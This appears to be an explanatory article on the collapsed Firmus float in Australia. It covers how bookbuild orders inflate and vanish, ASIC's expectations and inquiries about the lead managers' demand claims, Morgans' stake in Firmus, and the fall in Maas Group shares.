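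"Well in excess" has no agreed meaning. Most firms in ASIC's review took the similar phrase "well covered" to mean bids for at least twice the shares on sale, but some would use it for bids of 1.2 to 1.5 times the shares on sale if the bidders were high-quality institutions. For an offer of A$7.1 billion, the phrase could therefore describe bids of about A$8.5 billion or of more than A$14 billion.

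### How a full order book can empty

Suppose funds together want 98% of the shares on sale, and each expects to receive only three-quarters of its order. They will then order 1.3 times the number of shares on sale (0.98 divided by 0.75). News that the offer is oversubscribed can raise the total further, because each fund then expects a smaller part of its order and asks for more.

The same process reverses when demand weakens. A fund that wants 10 million shares and has asked for 20 million could receive all 20 million if others drop out. It will cut its order as soon as it hears they are leaving, and every other fund that exaggerated will want to do the same.

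Some bidders also plan to sell almost immediately. ASIC studied almost 300 Australian floats between July 2014 and June 2018 and found that shares traded an average of 11.6% above their offer price on the first day, with a median gain of 5.6%. An investor who expects such a gain may order shares it does not want to keep, and will cancel if the gain starts to look doubtful. The news about CDC on 6 October or the talk of a lower price could have raised that doubt about Firmus.

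An invented order book shows how these changes add up. In this example, a company offers 100 million shares at A$10 and, like Firmus, reserves half for existing shareholders. Orders are in millions of shares.

| Bidder | Early indication | Firm order at A$10 | Firm order at A$9 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shareholders | 50 | 50 | 50 | No change |
| Pension fund | 20 | 10 | 10 | Asked for twice what it wanted |
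| Hedge fund | 25 | 5 | 5 | No longer expects a quick gain |
| Overseas fund | 20 | 0 | 20 | Will not pay more than A$9 |
| A broker's private clients | 15 | 10 | 10 | The broker overestimated their interest |
| Total | 130 | 75 | 95 | |

Early demand is 1.3 times the number of shares on offer, but firm orders at A$10 cover only three-quarters of them. Cutting the price to A$9 brings back the overseas fund but still leaves 5 million shares unsold. Demand from outside investors falls more sharply than total demand. They first ask for 80 million shares, 1.6 times the 50 million open to them, but order only 25 million at A$10.

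Whether the managers in this example could honestly have called the offer oversubscribed depends on what they knew. They did nothing wrong by counting the hedge fund's 25 million shares at first, because the fund changed its mind later. But if the overseas fund had told them that A$9 was its limit, they should not have counted its order as demand at A$10, and without it the bids were only 1.1 times the offer. If they also knew that the pension fund wanted only half of what it had asked for, they should have counted 100 million shares, the same number as were on sale.

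Firmus's price was public from 1 October, so bids at lower prices cannot justify claims made after that date about demand at A$11. Withdrawals, exaggerated orders and a heavy reliance on existing shareholders are all possible explanations for the collapse. Half the offer was reserved for existing shareholders, so they could have filled half the book before any outsider placed an order.

Managers can also add to the exaggeration. ASIC found that the teams compiling the orders generally accept their sales desks' figures at face value. In one case, a large institution gave the dollar value of shares it wanted to receive and let a salesperson choose the size of the bid. A fund may also place the same order with more than one manager, and the managers have to find and remove the duplicates.

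### What the law expects of managers

Australian law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in connection with financial products. A person can break this rule without meaning to deceive, and a literally true statement can still mislead if it leaves out something important. ASIC warned in 2018 that poor conduct in messaging about demand could breach the prohibition. Licensed firms must also provide their services efficiently, honestly and fairly, and since 2019 courts have been able to fine those that do not.

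ASIC expects managers to have a "reasonable basis" for any message that an offer is covered. When counting bids, they should leave out their own orders and those of their employees and related fund managers. They should also exclude any bid that looks excessive, given what they know about the investor. If a message is wrong or stops being true, they should send a new one.

This guidance does not ask managers to exclude a company's existing shareholders, so the managers of the Firmus float could have counted orders for the reserved half and still followed it. An investor who knew only the total might have been misled about how many shares outsiders wanted, but that complaint is weaker after 5 October, when Bloomberg and Reuters reported the plan to reserve half the offer.

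The expectation that managers correct outdated messages could cause them more trouble. By the night of Wednesday 7 October, the team knew that the response at A$11 was poor. If managers had told investors that the offer was oversubscribed, and then asked for firm bids without correcting that message, ASIC could object even if the original claim had been sound. Whether they sent a correction is not public. In 2018, most of the firms ASIC reviewed could not clearly explain how they handled outdated messages.

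ASIC's guidance is not itself law. The Law Council of Australia argued in its response, *ASIC Report 605 on Allocations in Equity Raising Transactions*, that a firm should not be considered deficient merely because its compliance staff had not adopted every recommended practice, such as reviewing bookbuild messages. That is a fair point about internal checks, but it does not help a manager who had no reasonable basis for a claim about demand.

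### ASIC's inquiry

Liberal senator Dave Sharma wrote to ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, about institutional investors' concerns over the lead managers' conduct. Court replied on 28 October that ASIC knew of questions about whether the information the managers gave investors was "accurate, appropriately qualified and supported by a reasonable basis" at the time. She wrote that ASIC was making "targeted inquiries" of the managers, according to Reuters' *Australia’s corporate regulator probes Firmus IPO bankers, The Australian reports* (2026).

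Under Court's wording, the managers need to show that the orders they held when they spoke gave them a reasonable basis for their claims. The offer's later failure does not prove that they lacked one.

Answering Sharma's questions at a Senate hearing in Canberra on 29 October, Court said that ASIC had not opened a formal investigation but was making inquiries into a "very significant" event and had contacted the lead managers. ASIC can begin a formal investigation when it has reason to suspect a breach of the law, and can then require people to answer questions under oath. Its inquiries do not imply that it has reason to suspect a breach.

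Court said ASIC would look at correspondence such as the Morgans email and at the broader context. She cautioned that a failed float was not necessarily a market failure or a sign of wrongdoing, The Queenslander reported.

Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan declined to comment for *Australia’s corporate regulator probing failed $5 billion Firmus IPO* (Murdoch, 2026), and Bank of America declined to comment for the other Reuters article. Morgans had not responded by the time either article appeared.

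The managers' records should settle much of the dispute. Firms record investors' bids as they come in, so ASIC can try to establish what bids the managers held on the day of each message. If genuine bids at A$11 were for more shares than were on sale that day, the claim was accurate when the managers made it, however quickly the funds then withdrew. The Morgans email also gives ASIC exact words to compare with the orders, whereas the firms in ASIC's 2018 review generally updated investors by word of mouth.

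ASIC has acted over claims about demand before. In July 2018, it accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from Goldman Sachs's Australian business over concerns about the bank's statements to potential investors on minimum demand in a block trade, the sale of a large parcel of shares. Goldman had to review its procedures and made a community benefit payment of A$500,000. That is small compared with the fees on an offer like Firmus's, where even a 1% fee would have earned the four managers A$71 million. But ASIC warned in its 2018 report that it could take formal enforcement action in future cases.

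Investors would find it harder to seek compensation, because nobody bought Firmus shares in the offer. Someone who relied on the reported demand when buying shares in Maas Group, Firmus's listed supplier and part-owner, did lose money, but would have to link the loss to what the managers said. ASIC does not appear to have announced a formal investigation or any findings by early December.

### Morgans' stake in Firmus

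Court also confirmed that ASIC was examining how Morgans managed potential conflicts of interest, because the broker reportedly held a significant stake in Firmus. The size of the stake is not public. Each 1% of the existing shares would have been worth about A$366 million at A$11 a share, compared with about A$150 million at the August valuation.

All four managers had a reason to want the sale completed, since managers typically receive their fees only then. Morgans was also a shareholder, so it would have gained from a high price while its clients were deciding whether to pay it. Capital Brief's *‘There’s always going to be haters’* described Curtis presenting Firmus to brokers and investors at a Morgans breakfast months before the offer.

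Brokers sometimes argue that clients are reassured when their adviser has "skin in the game". ASIC heard this from mid-sized firms whose employees bought shares in the same offers as clients. The argument makes sense for those firms, because an employee who pays the same price as clients also loses money if the price is too high. It is much weaker for a firm that bought earlier at a lower price, because that firm gains when new investors pay more.

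It also matters whether Morgans owned the shares itself or held them for clients. If it held them for clients, those clients would have received the profit, but some Morgans clients would still have benefited from a high price while others were being asked to pay it.

The law allows such conflicts but requires licensed firms to have adequate arrangements for managing them, which can include telling clients about a stake or separating the staff who advise clients from those who run the sale. In 2017, ASIC accepted an undertaking from Foster Stockbroking over concerns that the broker had favoured its own directors when allocating shares. Foster made a community benefit payment of A$80,000. Firmus never allocated shares in its float, so the issue for Morgans is more likely to be what it told clients about its stake, and whether it counted any of its own orders when it called the offer oversubscribed.

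### Maas Group

Maas owned 3.2% of Firmus and supplied it with electrical equipment, so buying Maas shares was one of the few ways the public could invest in Firmus before the float. Maas was also selling its construction-materials division for up to A$1.7 billion and shifting towards data centres.

In August, Maas committed another A$300 million to Firmus at A$230 a share, according to The Bull's *What A Difference 10 Days Make For Maas Group Shares* (2026). Firmus probably split each of its shares into about 50 between then and the proposed float at A$11, because A$230 is about 50 times the A$4.50 or so that the August valuation implied.

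Maas shares had their sharpest one-day fall on 8 October, the day before Firmus withdrew the offer, although AAP reported that the fall came after the withdrawal. International Business Times' *Maas Group Shares Plunge 23 Percent to A$4.92* (2026) attributed the fall to reports of weak global demand and a possible price cut. The shares closed at A$4.96, according to The Bull's *Maas Group Shares Give Back YTD Gains In One Day* (2026).

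| Date | Maas share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A$6.39 at close | Firmus's order book was open |
| 8 October | A$4.96 at close | Newspapers reported a possible price cut |
| 15 October | A$3.21 at the day's low | Firmus had withdrawn the float six days earlier |
| 23 November | A$3.27 | Maas halted trading before news about its land |
| 30 November | A$3.06 at close | Maas confirmed that a land deal had broken down |

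Maas shares fell in October by almost A$4, from a recent high of A$7.15 to A$3.21, which was more than the loss of the float price alone would explain. Analysts at the bank Macquarie had estimated that, with Firmus valued at A$43.7 billion, Maas's stake in Firmus was worth about A$4.00 per Maas share. At the August valuation of about A$15 billion, the stake would have been worth about A$1.40 per share. Even if Maas's share price had included the full A$4.00, returning to the August valuation would have lowered it by only about A$2.60.

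Investors may have decided that Firmus was worth less than in August, or worried about its orders with Maas. JLE, a Maas subsidiary, had about A$1.1 billion of work orders from Firmus for power equipment. Maas told the market that it had received A$373 million in cash and expected the work to continue through 2027. It also said its contracts remained in place however Firmus raised its money. If all of that cash was for those orders, Maas still had about A$730 million to collect from a customer that had just failed to raise A$7.1 billion. The investment bank Jefferies dropped its buy recommendation on Maas shares and cut its price target from A$7.00 to A$4.85.

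Listed companies in Australia must promptly disclose information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on their share price, with some exceptions for confidential matters. The ASX also questioned Maas. In her letter to Sharma, Court wrote that there appeared to be no problem with Maas's compliance. On the information then available, she thought its announcements and its answers to the ASX had kept the market informed.

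That view was provisional but reasonable. Maas had to disclose what it knew, and a shareholder with 3.2% would not necessarily know how many orders the managers had received. Maas may have had nothing to announce about the float before the newspapers reported that demand was weak.

The falls in late November had a separate cause. Maas halted trading in its shares on 23 November before an announcement about land it owned in Western Sydney, according to The Bull's *Why Are Maas Group Shares Halted, and What Comes Next?* (2026). A week later Maas confirmed that a major transaction involving the land had collapsed, and its shares fell another 6.42%, according to The Bull's *Maas Group Shares Hit Lowest Level In Years* (2026).
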